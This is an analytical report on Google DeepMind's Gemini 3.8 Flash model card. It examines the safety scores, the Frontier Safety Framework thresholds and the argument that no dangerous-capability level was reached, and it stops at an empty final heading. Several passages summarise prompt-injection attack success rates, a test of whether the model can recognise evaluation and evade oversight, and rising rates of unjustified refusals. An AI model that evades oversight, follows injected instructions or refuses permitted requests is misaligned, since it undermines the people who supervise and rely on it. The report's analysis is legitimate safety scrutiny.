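# Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash Model Card (September 2026)

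## The model, its card and Google's safety thresholds

Gemini 3.8 Flash is a general-purpose AI model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and answers in text. Google released it on 2 September 2026 with a model card, a short public document that describes a model, how its developer tested it and its known limits.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card (2026) largely compares the model with its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, released about three weeks earlier. It reports five automated safety scores, each given as a change from 3.7 Flash, and briefly describes testing by people. Google DeepMind also judges that the new model is unlikely to have reached any of the capability levels that Google associates with serious harm. It used its results for 3.7 Flash to reach this judgement.

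### The model

The large models in Google's Gemini family are called Pro. In February 2026, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) described the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Flash models are smaller by design, according to TNW's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026), and Google sells them on speed and price. At launch, the first Flash model of the Gemini 3 generation cost less than a quarter as much as Gemini 3 Pro, according to Kilpatrick's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (2025). The lower price matters most to developers whose software calls a model many thousands of times a day.

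In September 2026, though, Google's smaller models were not necessarily weaker. Google had not released a new Pro model since early in the year, and Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant* described Gemini 3.5 Pro, announced in May, as still to come. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google called Gemini 3.8 its best reasoning and coding model yet. The name "Flash" therefore tells readers about price and speed but does not reliably indicate how much harm a model could help someone do.

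3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash release in six weeks. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists 3.6 Flash under 21 July, 3.7 Flash under 13 August and 3.8 Flash under 2 September. Google claims gains over 3.7 Flash in software engineering, multi-step reasoning and agentic tasks, where a model works through a job over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. It attributes these gains partly to the model's persistence on hard tasks, where it takes extra reasoning steps and calls its tools repeatedly before answering. This can also make it use more tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure and price a model's input and output). Developers who care more about cost can turn the effort down or stay on 3.7 Flash.

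The model can take in up to about a million tokens at once and write up to about 64,000. The exact limits on the developer page, Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), are 1,048,576 and 65,536, and the same page offers three settings for how long the model reasons: low, medium and high. Google DeepMind recommends the model for "production-ready agents", with software engineering, agent tasks and complex knowledge work as the main uses. The card names six channels:

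- the Gemini app;
- Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, for businesses;
- Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, through which developers build the model into their own products;
- AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search;
- Google Antigravity, a tool for developing software with agents.

The introductory price is $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. Both prices double after the end of the year, as TNW reported.

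Google released a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, on the same day. It finds and repairs security flaws in software, and Google offers it only to what it calls trusted defenders (government authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers) through an access scheme named the Fairwind Program. Google says the two variants share the same core, but the Cyber variant has looser safeguards on cybersecurity requests. The 3.8 Flash card does not mention the Cyber variant, and Google DeepMind's index has no separate card for it.

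### What a model card is for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record in nine sections, including intended use, training data and ethical considerations. The card should break down test results by groups of people and conditions of use, and state how a version differs from earlier ones.

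*Model Cards for Model Reporting* gave two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Google has adapted the format for models like Gemini, which aren't built for a single task. According to Google's *Model Cards* page, the newer cards cover intended usage, limitations, risks and mitigations, and ethical and safety considerations. Google describes them as technical documents for developers that companies, regulators and ordinary users may also find useful.

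The 3.8 card opens with a narrower aim for Gemini model cards, which is to give "essential information", including known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. Google DeepMind writes on its frontier safety page that separate safety reports hold the full results of its evaluations for the most serious risks, and that the model cards summarize them. Readers can therefore reasonably expect the card to state how the model did on safety, but not to include every test.

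### The card, part by part

The 3.8 Flash card has twenty passages under separate headings. Ten have their own content, and eight only refer the reader to the 3.7 Flash card. The other two, on known limitations and frontier safety, give some content and refer the reader elsewhere for the rest.

| Part of the card | Content of its own | Only a pointer to the 3.7 card |
|---|---|---|
| Model information | Description, dependencies, inputs, outputs | Architecture |
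| Model data | None | Training dataset, training data processing |
| Implementation and sustainability | None | Hardware, software |
| Distribution | Channels, terms of use | None |
| Evaluation | Approach to benchmarks, results | None |
| Intended usage and limitations | Intended usage; known limitations, with a pointer for more | Acceptable usage |
| Ethics and content safety | Automated test results, human red teaming | Evaluation approach, safety policies |
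| Frontier safety assessment | One paragraph of reasoning, with a pointer for more | None |

The card's only information about how Google DeepMind made the model is that 3.8 Flash "is based on" 3.7 Flash. It repeats this phrase in the passages on architecture, training dataset, hardware and software, each time before referring readers elsewhere. It does not describe any data or training added for 3.8 Flash, although Google's launch post credits part of the improvement to "rigorous training" in cybersecurity.

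The sections with their own content vary in how much of it is new. The evaluation section lists the fields Google DeepMind tested, including coding, knowledge work, computer use and scientific reasoning, and links to a separate page for the methods. The section on known limitations covers hallucinations (confident false statements), occasional slowness, and a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, or January 2025 in some subjects. Nearly all of this already appeared in the card for the previous model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). The only new sentence is a warning that the model may use more tokens at higher effort levels. The line on acceptable usage still has "Gemini 3.7 Flash" where the new model's name should be, presumably a copying error.

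The two deferrals to the 3.7 card under ethics and content safety make the safety results hard to interpret. The scores below them measure how well the model keeps to Google's safety policies, but the card does not list those policies or explain how the tests work. In both places, the 3.7 card in turn refers readers to the card for 3.6 Flash.

### What Google DeepMind concludes

Google DeepMind finds that 3.8 Flash performs similarly to 3.7 Flash on tone and on content safety, which concerns ordinary policy violations in the model's answers. It also says that unjustified refusals, meaning refusals of borderline requests the model could have answered safely, remain low. The one exception it reports is a slight regression in languages other than English. The company bases these findings on the five automated scores.

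The card also describes red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly to find its weaknesses. Specialists from outside the model's development team did this by hand. Google DeepMind reports that the model met the launch thresholds for child safety and did as well as 3.7 Flash or better on content policies generally. It also reports that the testers found "no egregious concerns" when they searched beyond the strict policies.

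The last conclusion, about severe harm, is that 3.8 Flash is "unlikely to reach any T/CCLs", Google DeepMind's Tracked or Critical Capability Levels. The company infers this because it had tested 3.7 Flash and found that it reached none of these levels, and then assessed 3.8 Flash as having no meaningful new capabilities and no material increases in performance in the areas they cover.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

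The capability levels come from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or FSF, the company's protocol for detecting and handling severe risks from its most capable models. The first version dates from May 2024. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, applies to 3.8 Flash. The card treats ordinary content violations separately because they fall under Google's other safety practices rather than the FSF.

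The FSF covers four domains of risk:

- **CBRN**: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.
- **Cyber**: help with a cyber attack.
- **Harmful manipulation**: misuse of a model that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations.
- **Machine learning R&D and misalignment**: models that greatly speed up or automate AI research, or that could undermine human control over them.

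The FSF sets at least one Critical Capability Level (CCL) in each domain. There are five, including two for machine learning R&D. A CCL is a level of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to a disaster in that domain, then asks what minimum set of capabilities a model would need for them.

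Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for risks of significant but not severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google DeepMind updated in April 2026, says TCLs are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. So far, only CBRN and the combined domain of machine learning R&D and misalignment have a TCL. The claim that a model reaches no T/CCL therefore covers seven levels.

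Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, as a warning that a model may reach the CCL before the company next runs its full set of tests, the critical capability assessment. The company can draw on test scores, expert opinion and other information to decide where to set the threshold. Unlike a CCL or a TCL, an alert threshold does not describe what a model can do in the world.

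The CBRN domain has all three. Its CCL is a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help, compared with a world without generative AI, to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Its TCL has nearly the same wording, except that the attacks in question could cause significant but not severe harm. What Google DeepMind has to do next depends on which line a model crosses:

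- At the **alert threshold**, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually involve safeguards. If the model turns out to be far from the CCL and the risk acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold.
- At the **TCL**, the company must develop safeguards, test them and assess the risk that remains. An internal governance body has to find that risk acceptable before a general release.
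- At the **CCL**, all of this applies and the company must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have brought the severe risk down to an acceptable level. The FSF also recommends stronger protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft.

The FSF treats a model that reaches neither a TCL nor a CCL as an acceptable risk for release, even if the model has crossed an alert threshold. An alert does call for attention and a plan.

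The distances between the thresholds are harder to work out. A researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, points out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the CBRN TCL and CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the FSF does not explain the difference in practice. The FSF also does not state whether the alert threshold lies above or below the TCL. By Google DeepMind's own assessment, 3.7 Flash reached the CBRN alert threshold but not the TCL, even though the company places the alert threshold only marginally short of the CCL, which would suggest that it lies above the TCL. The three thresholds therefore cannot be read as a simple ascending scale.

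## The content safety results and what they can show

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly better than 3.7 Flash on two of Google DeepMind's five automated safety evaluations, worse on two and the same on one. The changes are in percentage points (pp).

| Test | What it measures | Better direction | Change from 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Violations of Google's safety policies in written answers to written prompts | Lower | -0.4 pp (better) |
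| Multilingual safety | Policy violations across several languages | Lower | +5.4 pp (worse) |
| Image-to-text safety | Policy violations in written answers to prompts with images | Lower | 0.0 pp |
| Tone | How objective the tone of the model's responses is | Higher | +0.2 pp (better) |
| Unjustified refusals | Refusals of borderline prompts that the model could have answered safely | Lower | +1.1 pp (worse) |

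The card has only a one-line description of each test. Google DeepMind's older *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) states that a change in a safety score is a change in the violation rate. The cards also mention query sets and flagged content, so presumably the model answers a set of prompts and software flags the answers that seem to break a policy.

Four of the five changes are close to one point or smaller. The fifth is in multilingual safety, which got worse by 5.4 points. Google DeepMind writes that it "regressed slightly", but earlier results on this test got worse by much less: 0.2 points in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), 0.1 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), and 1.55 in the 2.5 Flash card. When multilingual safety improved by a similar amount, 5.45 points, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the company used a stronger word,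 writing that the model "outperforms" its predecessor.

### A change without a base rate

Whether an increase of 5.4 percentage points is slight depends on 3.7 Flash's violation rate (the base rate), which Google DeepMind does not publish. For example, if 3.7 Flash had broken a policy in 1% of its multilingual answers, 3.8 Flash would do so in 6.4%, more than six times as often. If the base rate had been 20%, the new rate would be 25.4%, about a quarter higher, and the original 20% would be a bigger worry than the increase. The card would show +5.4 pp in both cases.

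If the score is a share of answers, the software must have flagged at least 5.4% of 3.8 Flash's answers on the multilingual test, because the base rate cannot be below zero. The score sets no useful upper limit, because the base rate could be much higher. A base rate of 20% is plausible for tests of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* lists a fall of 21.7 points in image-to-text safety compared with 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the older model must have failed at least that share of the image test. These rates don't show how often ordinary users see bad answers, since developers usually fill safety tests with prompts that are likely to cause trouble.

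Google has published absolute rates before. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers attacks in which an email contains hidden instructions to leak a user's private information. For each model, the results table lists both the attack's success rate over 500 scenarios and the change from an older model. One type of attack succeeded 17.2 percentage points less often against Gemini 2.0 Flash than against 1.5 Flash, but it still succeeded 67.2% of the time. The same type of attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against 2.5 Flash.

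The number of prompts also matters. Suppose the two rates were 20% and 25.4%, and each model had answered its own random sample of 500 prompts. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 5.2 points, so the real change could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice what the card shows. With 5,000 prompts, the margin would shrink to about 1.6 points. If both models answered the same prompts, as they probably did, the margin would normally be narrower in either case. With 500 prompts, the smaller changes of 0.4 and 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. Google DeepMind gives neither sample sizes nor margins of error, although it writes that it expects its automated results to vary.

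The model card doesn't list the languages either. The score could rise by 5.4 points because the model got slightly worse in every language or much worse in one. With ten equally weighted languages, for example, a 54-point rise in one and no change in the rest would produce the same figure. A company that wants to offer the model in Hindi or Polish cannot tell from the card whether the regression affects its users.

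### The same five tests across four Flash cards

The September scores are easier to interpret alongside earlier ones. The table below shows the results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and the next three Flash model cards. Each card compares a model with its immediate predecessor, and the last column adds up the four changes.

| Test | 3.5 vs 3 Flash (May) | 3.6 vs 3.5 (July) | 3.7 vs 3.6 (August) | 3.8 vs 3.7 (September) | Sum |
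|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety (lower is better) | -3.9 | -1.35 | +1.17 | -0.4 | -4.48 |
| Multilingual safety (lower is better) | -2.6 | -5.45 | -0.48 | +5.4 | -3.13 |
| Image-to-text safety (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Tone (higher is better) | +8.9 | -3.31 | -0.47 | +0.2 | +5.32 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | +0.8 | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 | +2.99 |

Multilingual safety improved by 5.45 points in July and 0.48 in August, then worsened by 5.4 in September. Added together, these changes make 3.8 Flash only about half a point better than 3.5 Flash.

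Unjustified refusals rose at all four steps, by about 3 points in total. Google DeepMind calls them low in all four cards. Each rise is small, and someone who reads only the newest card will not notice that it is the fourth in a row. But Google DeepMind had reported a 10.4-point fall from 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash just before these rises, so the newer models may well still refuse fewer reasonable requests than 2.5 Flash did.

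These sums are only indicative. In all four cards, Google DeepMind cautions that it computed the results with improved evaluations and that they are "not directly comparable" with results in earlier cards. The company refines its automated tests to reduce wrong flags and missed violations, and it updates the prompts. The multilingual test on which 3.7 Flash gained 0.48 points in August may therefore differ from the one on which 3.8 Flash lost 5.4 in September. Comparisons within a single card should still hold if Google DeepMind ran both models on the same version of the test, which the cards imply but do not state.

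There are good reasons to change a safety test. *Gemini 2.5* says that Google updates the prompts in a separate set of tests, which it uses for release decisions, as risks change and as models handle new kinds of input. It also says these updates make strict comparisons between model families difficult. Google could make results easier to compare over time by running a few older models on each new version of a test and publishing the rates.

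The column heading names 3.7 Flash as the comparison, but the tone row's footnote describes a positive score as an improvement over Gemini 3 Flash, a model from December 2025. The 3.7 card has the same mismatch. Someone probably copied the footnote from the 3.5 card, where the wording is almost identical and was correct because 3 Flash was the comparison.

The sums put tone about 5 points above 3 Flash, whereas the gain would be 0.2 points if the footnote were correct, so the column heading is more likely to be right. The description of the test also changed, from the tone of the model's refusals in the 3.7 card to the tone of its responses in the 3.8 card. Google DeepMind does not say whether the test itself changed.

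### What the human testers found

People checked the model in two ways, by red teaming and by reviewing answers that the software had flagged.

The red teamers found no decline from 3.7 Flash on content policies, and the model met the child safety thresholds that expert teams had developed. Google DeepMind does not give those thresholds, the number of attempts or the languages the testers used. For problems outside the strict policies, the testers compared the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than 3.7 Flash.

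The review of flagged answers is more direct evidence about the multilingual score. Reviewers looked for egregious or dangerous material, and Google DeepMind reports that the losses were "overwhelmingly" false positives (acceptable answers that the software flagged) or violations that were not egregious.

This explanation is reasonable, though limited. Automated graders make mistakes, perhaps more of them outside English. A simple violation rate also counts a mild lapse the same as a dangerous one, so it can make a regression look more serious than it is. The review is some evidence that the extra violations are mostly minor, because Google DeepMind could not honestly have written that sentence if the reviewers had found many answers with usable instructions for violence.

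False positives could account for the 5.4-point rise only if 3.8 Flash set off more of them than 3.7 Flash did, because any that affected both models equally would cancel out when Google DeepMind subtracted one rate from the other. That could have happened if 3.8 Flash's answers are longer, for instance, but the card gives no evidence of it. Google DeepMind also does not separate the false positives from the mild violations. The regression would be largely measurement error if nearly all the losses were false positives, but if most were mild violations, the model really did get worse. The company's own summary treats the rise as a regression.

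The same sentence about manual review also appears in the cards for 3 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. It is used both in the 3.6 Flash card, where multilingual safety improved by 5.45 points, and in the 3.8 Flash card, where it fell by nearly as much.

Google DeepMind gave more detail in the 2.5 Flash card, which reported larger regressions of 8.7 points in text-to-text safety and 12.9 in image-to-text safety. It said the non-egregious losses came mainly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. Readers could use this explanation to judge whether the regression mattered for a given product, but the later cards omit it.

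The 2.5 Flash card also points to another possible cause. Google had trained the Gemini 2.5 models to follow instructions better, and they answered more of the prompts that older models had wrongly refused, which gave them more chances to break a policy. This explanation fits 3.8 Flash poorly because its unjustified refusals also rose. It could still be true if the model now refuses less in other languages and more in English, but the 3.8 Flash card does not break down refusals by language.

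The red teaming results are consistent with the multilingual score. Red teamers search for serious failures, while the automated test counts how often failures of any severity occur. The red teamers could easily have missed a rise in mild violations in a few languages, particularly if they worked mostly in English. On this evidence, 3.8 Flash probably breaks Google's content policies more often than 3.7 Flash in at least some languages, mostly in minor ways, though it is unclear how much more often.

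### Prompt injection

None of the five tests covers prompt injection, a major risk for a model that Google recommends for running agents. In indirect prompt injection, as the US standards agency NIST describes it, an attacker puts malicious instructions into material an agent may read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. The agent may then follow those instructions instead of the user's.

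Google claims in its launch post that the Gemini 3.8 models have made "a significant leap in prompt injection robustness", as measured by the security firm Gray Swan. The text of the post gives no success rate for the attacks, and the model card does not mention prompt injection.

A large improvement from an unknown starting point is as hard to interpret as the multilingual score. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Models such as Gemini 3 Pro did worse, with rates as high as 92%. A model that starts near that level could improve a great deal and still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker, so a useful result would give both the success rate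 and the number of attempts.

Anthropic puts such results in its main safety document, the system card. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, includes a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, according to a comparison of developers' disclosures by the technology news site VentureBeat.

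## The argument that no dangerous-capability threshold is reached

Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 3.8 Flash is unlikely to reach any Tracked or Critical Capability Level (T/CCL) because 3.7 Flash reached none and 3.8 Flash has no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the domains that the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) covers. It makes this argument instead of reporting a full set of dangerous-capability tests on 3.8 Flash.

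The conclusion also needs a third premise, which the card leaves out. 3.7 Flash must have been far enough below each level that a small gain, or one that Google DeepMind failed to detect, would not take 3.8 Flash over it. Suppose a level sat at 100 on some scale and the company could not reliably detect gains of less than 5. Finding no material increase would rule out a crossing if 3.7 Flash had scored 70, but not if it had scored 97. The argument depends on this distance, although nobody can measure it exactly because the FSF defines its levels in words.

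### What Google DeepMind found in 3.7 Flash

Google DeepMind evaluated 3.7 Flash against all seven levels. The table shows the results and the alert thresholds, which are early warnings that exist only for CCLs.

| Level | Level reached? | Alert threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | No | Not applicable |
| CBRN uplift (CCL) | No | Yes |
| Cyber uplift (CCL) | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation (CCL) | No | No |
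| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | No | Not applicable |
| Machine learning R&D, acceleration (CCL) | No | No |
| Machine learning R&D, automation (CCL) | No | No |

Of the domains the 3.7 card covers, the model came closest to a CCL in CBRN. Experts tried to get dangerous help from the model in two scenarios, and it gave them a modest advantage over what people could find on the web. Some of the experts obtained accurate, usable information for the "full harm journey" in both scenarios, which presumably means every stage from planning an attack to carrying it out. Google DeepMind therefore judged that the model had reached the alert threshold, but placed it below the CCL because the average red-teaming scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

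The company's reason for ruling out the lower CBRN level, the TCL, is harder to reconcile with this. It says the model lacks the expert knowledge and practical depth needed to complete the most important harm journeys, yet some experts got usable information for one entire journey. Both can be true if the experts supplied what the model lacked. The CBRN levels concern people with low to medium resources, who often couldn't do that. But this explanation implies that 3.7 Flash stayed below these levels partly because it needed skilled guidance, and a successor that needed less guidance would be closer to them.

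On cyber, the 3.7 card reports only that the model reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. It does not describe the tests or how close the model came to the CCL.

The other results are less concerning. In studies with human participants, 3.7 Flash could somewhat influence people's beliefs and behaviour in one-to-one conversations, but not enough to reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind cautions that its tests may not have shown everything the model can do. In machine learning R&D, the model could complete individual coding tasks but needed human help to combine them into a whole research project.

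For the stealth and situational awareness TCL, Google DeepMind asks whether a model can work out its circumstances and get around basic oversight well enough to seriously undermine human control. 3.7 Flash was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at working out its circumstances and about the same at getting around oversight. It could tell when it was in a test but could not get past the test's restrictions.

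The 3.7 card gives no scores for any of these tests and links to a separate FSF report for Gemini 3.7. Some earlier cards included a few scores. In February, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which 1 represents human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind put the model below the alert threshold but did not say what score would reach it, so readers could not tell how far below it the model was.

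### When a new version needs a full assessment

The FSF does not require a full assessment of every release. Google DeepMind runs one before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version needs another only if it meets two conditions:

1. It has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. Google DeepMind believes that this increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

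Google DeepMind checks the first condition with a material capability change assessment, usually when it finishes a round of post-training (later training that shapes how a model behaves and works on tasks). The assessment draws on the model's provenance, size, input and output types, and scores on general capability benchmarks. For the second condition, the company "may also" run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model remains below the levels.

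The comparison has to be with the last version that had a full assessment. This is a sensible safeguard, because a company that compared each model only with the one before it could miss a series of small gains adding up to a large one. 3.8 Flash meets this requirement if 3.7 Flash had a full assessment, as the breadth of the 3.7 results suggests.

The card does not specify which checks Google DeepMind ran on 3.8 Flash. It refers to "our assessments", which could mean dangerous-capability tests or only a review of general benchmarks. Two of the four factors that the FSF lists are reassuring, since 3.8 Flash is based on 3.7 Flash and has the same input and output types. The card does not give the third, the model's size. The fourth, benchmark performance, is less reassuring because Google claims large improvements.

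The card's claim is also slightly narrower than the rule. The first condition in the FSF covers any material increase in performance, while the card claims only that there was no such increase "with respect to the domains" of the framework. In its launch post, Google credits 3.8 Flash with "substantial gains" over 3.7 Flash, which seem to meet the first condition as written. However, the FSF's glossary defines a material capability increase as one that could undermine the case for accepting the risk, so Google DeepMind can reasonably leave out gains unrelated to severe harm. It then has to show that the gains in 3.8 Flash are unrelated to severe harm.

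### How much the model improved

*Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), a post for the AI company Vellum, transcribes the results table that Google published at launch. In that table, 3.8 Flash scores 73.7% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software engineering tasks, and 3.7 Flash scores 65.3%. A second transcription, by Tabbit, has the same figures, and the 3.7 card lists the same score for 3.7 Flash. The table below adds the scores for 3.6 Flash from the 3.7 card.

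| Benchmark | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | Latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software engineering tasks) | 48.6% | 65.3% | 73.7% | +8.4 pp |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 78.0% | 85.8% | 89.4% | +3.6 pp |
| BioMysteryBench (bioinformatics, problems hard for humans) | 41.2% | 43.5% | 56.5% | +13.0 pp |
| LABBench2 (biology research tasks) | 76.1% | 82.1% | 86.2% | +4.1 pp |
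| HLE-Verified (expert questions in many fields) | 51.2% | 53.6% | 54.9% | +1.3 pp |

Coding performance improved about half as much from 3.7 to 3.8 as it did from 3.6 to 3.7. This helps Google's case, because the company ran a broad evaluation after the larger improvement. Still, 3.8 Flash fails about a quarter fewer DeepSWE tasks than 3.7 Flash, which is a considerable gain.

On the hard bioinformatics problems, however, 3.8 Flash gained 13 points, compared with a gain of 2.3 for 3.7 Flash. But the test seems to be small. All six scores that Zeeb lists for it correspond to whole numbers out of 85, so the gain may amount to 11 more correct answers. If the models had answered independent random samples of that size, the margin of error would be about 15 points. Bioinformatics is also mostly the analysis of biological data, which is very different from making a weapon. The result doesn't show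 that 3.8 Flash is more dangerous, but it is a reason to repeat at least the lighter CBRN tests, given that the model's predecessor had just reached the alert threshold.

The coding gains matter more directly for cyber risk. Finding a flaw in a large program takes many of the same skills as repairing one, such as reading unfamiliar code, running tools and persisting after failed attempts. Google credits part of the gains to cybersecurity training, which also suggests that the skills overlap.

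Google's own tests suggest that general improvements carry over to cybersecurity. Zeeb reports that on an internal benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in 20 programming languages, 3.7 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 58.9%, while 3.5 Flash Cyber, an older model built for security work, scored 46.6%. The new security model, 3.8 Flash Cyber, scored 71.0%. Zeeb gives no score for the standard 3.8 Flash, which would have been the most useful figure for judging the card's claim.

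The cyber risk may also have risen less than these scores did. The cyber CCL concerns whether a model helps with high-impact attacks in a way that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. To carry out such an attack, the attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it, and often has to move through a network and avoid detection. On longer and more varied agent tasks, 3.8 Flash is still well behind the best models. Zeeb reports that it scored 19.1% on Terminal-bench 4.0, compared with 51.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

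Some of the improvement may also come from the model's extra effort on hard tasks. Zeeb cites an estimate that 3.8 Flash uses about 30% more tokens per task. In its full assessments, Google DeepMind tries to give a model suitable tools and computing power to see what a determined user could do with it. If it did this with 3.7 Flash, it may already have measured much of what 3.8 Flash now does by default. In an earlier cyber test, Google DeepMind found that the extra reasoning in Deep Think mode did not make Gemini 3.1 Pro more capable, even with a lot of computing power.

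Google also says in the launch post that "long-running agentic loops" helped it evaluate and refine the models behind the release. This is relevant to machine learning R&D, where one CCL concerns models that Google has used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Using AI agents in development is far from enough to reach this level, and Google does not say which model ran the loops or how much time they saved. But the FSF allows Google DeepMind to use evidence about its own rate of progress when it assesses the CCLs in this domain, and the 3.8 card includes no such evidence.

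### The safety buffer

Google DeepMind explained in the 3.1 Pro card that it relies on a "safety buffer" to release models between full assessments. If a frontier model is below the alert threshold for a CCL, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach that CCL. It tests at fixed intervals and also when it detects a significant jump in capability.

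The buffer supplies the missing third premise only where the model has not reached the alert threshold. For 3.8 Flash, that covers three of the seven levels, the one for harmful manipulation and the two for machine learning R&D. The two TCLs have no alert thresholds, so the buffer does not apply to them in this form. In CBRN and cyber, 3.7 Flash had already crossed the alert thresholds, so no buffer was left. According to the FSF, crossing an alert threshold means that a model may reach the CCL "in the foreseeable future", given how quickly capabilities are improving.

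3.8 Flash could still be below both CCLs, since a model can cross an alert threshold and remain far from the CCL. But to rely on this, the company would need evidence of the distance, and neither the 3.7 nor the 3.8 card says that 3.7 Flash was far from either CCL.

A series of comparisons can also make a change hard to trace, as in the CBRN domain. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold. Google DeepMind released 3.5 Flash in May and 3.6 Flash in July, judging each time that the new model had no material increase over 3.1 Pro in the FSF's domains. In August, 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold. The improvement from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash may explain this, or the company may have changed its tests. 3.5 or 3.6 Flash might also have reached the threshold if Google DeepMind had tested them as thoroughly.

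### How earlier Flash cards reached the same conclusion

Google DeepMind has inferred the safety of Flash models from other models since the start of the Gemini 3 generation, but the earlier inferences had better support. In December 2025, it justified releasing Gemini 3 Flash with the results for Gemini 3 Pro in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), stating that 3 Flash was less capable than 3 Pro. If that was right, it did not matter how far 3 Pro was below each dangerous-capability threshold, because 3 Flash would be even further below.

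The cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash rely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind described as its most generally capable model at the time. By then the Flash models were ahead in some areas. On DeepSWE v1.1, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro 12%, so the reference model was no longer stronger at coding. Additional testing made up for this in cyber, the domain where it mattered most. Both cards report that the company did this testing because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold, and that it found the new model below the CCL.

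For 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind draws conclusions about a stronger model from a weaker one, so the distance below each level matters more than it did for 3 Flash. Yet the 3.8 card has no passage like the one on additional cyber testing, although 3.7 Flash had reached the same alert threshold and Google had since trained the model further in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind may have run such tests without reporting them.

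### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

The second model that Google released on 2 September, the Cyber model, makes the omission more noticeable. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* (2026) explains that the two models share a core, but Google offers the Cyber model only through the Fairwind Program because its cybersecurity safeguards are looser. Zeeb lists the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Wiz among the program's first members.

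The looser treatment does not seem to extend to attacks on the model itself. According to Zeeb's transcription of a chart in the launch post, indirect prompt injection attacks in Gray Swan's tests succeeded 5.5% of the time against 3.8 Flash and 6.0% against the Cyber model, down from 9.2% against 3.7 Flash.

The shared core matters because the FSF defines its levels by what a model could do without safeguards. Refusals and usage monitoring therefore do not count towards keeping 3.8 Flash below the cyber CCL. The Cyber model has fewer restrictions, so it may better show what the core can do. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the Cyber model the company's most capable cybersecurity model (Plumb, 2026, *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*). It scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of the 83.8% that Zeeb's transcription gives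 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

Google adapted the Cyber model for security work, so these scores are not direct evidence about the standard model. They also mostly measure finding and repairing flaws, and Google says it prioritized repair over offensive skills such as exploitation. None of them shows that either model reaches the cyber CCL.

The Cyber model has no model card, and it might not need a full assessment under the FSF. Google DeepMind can skip a full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. Google has not said whether it considers the Fairwind Program such a release.

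### The case for Google's approach

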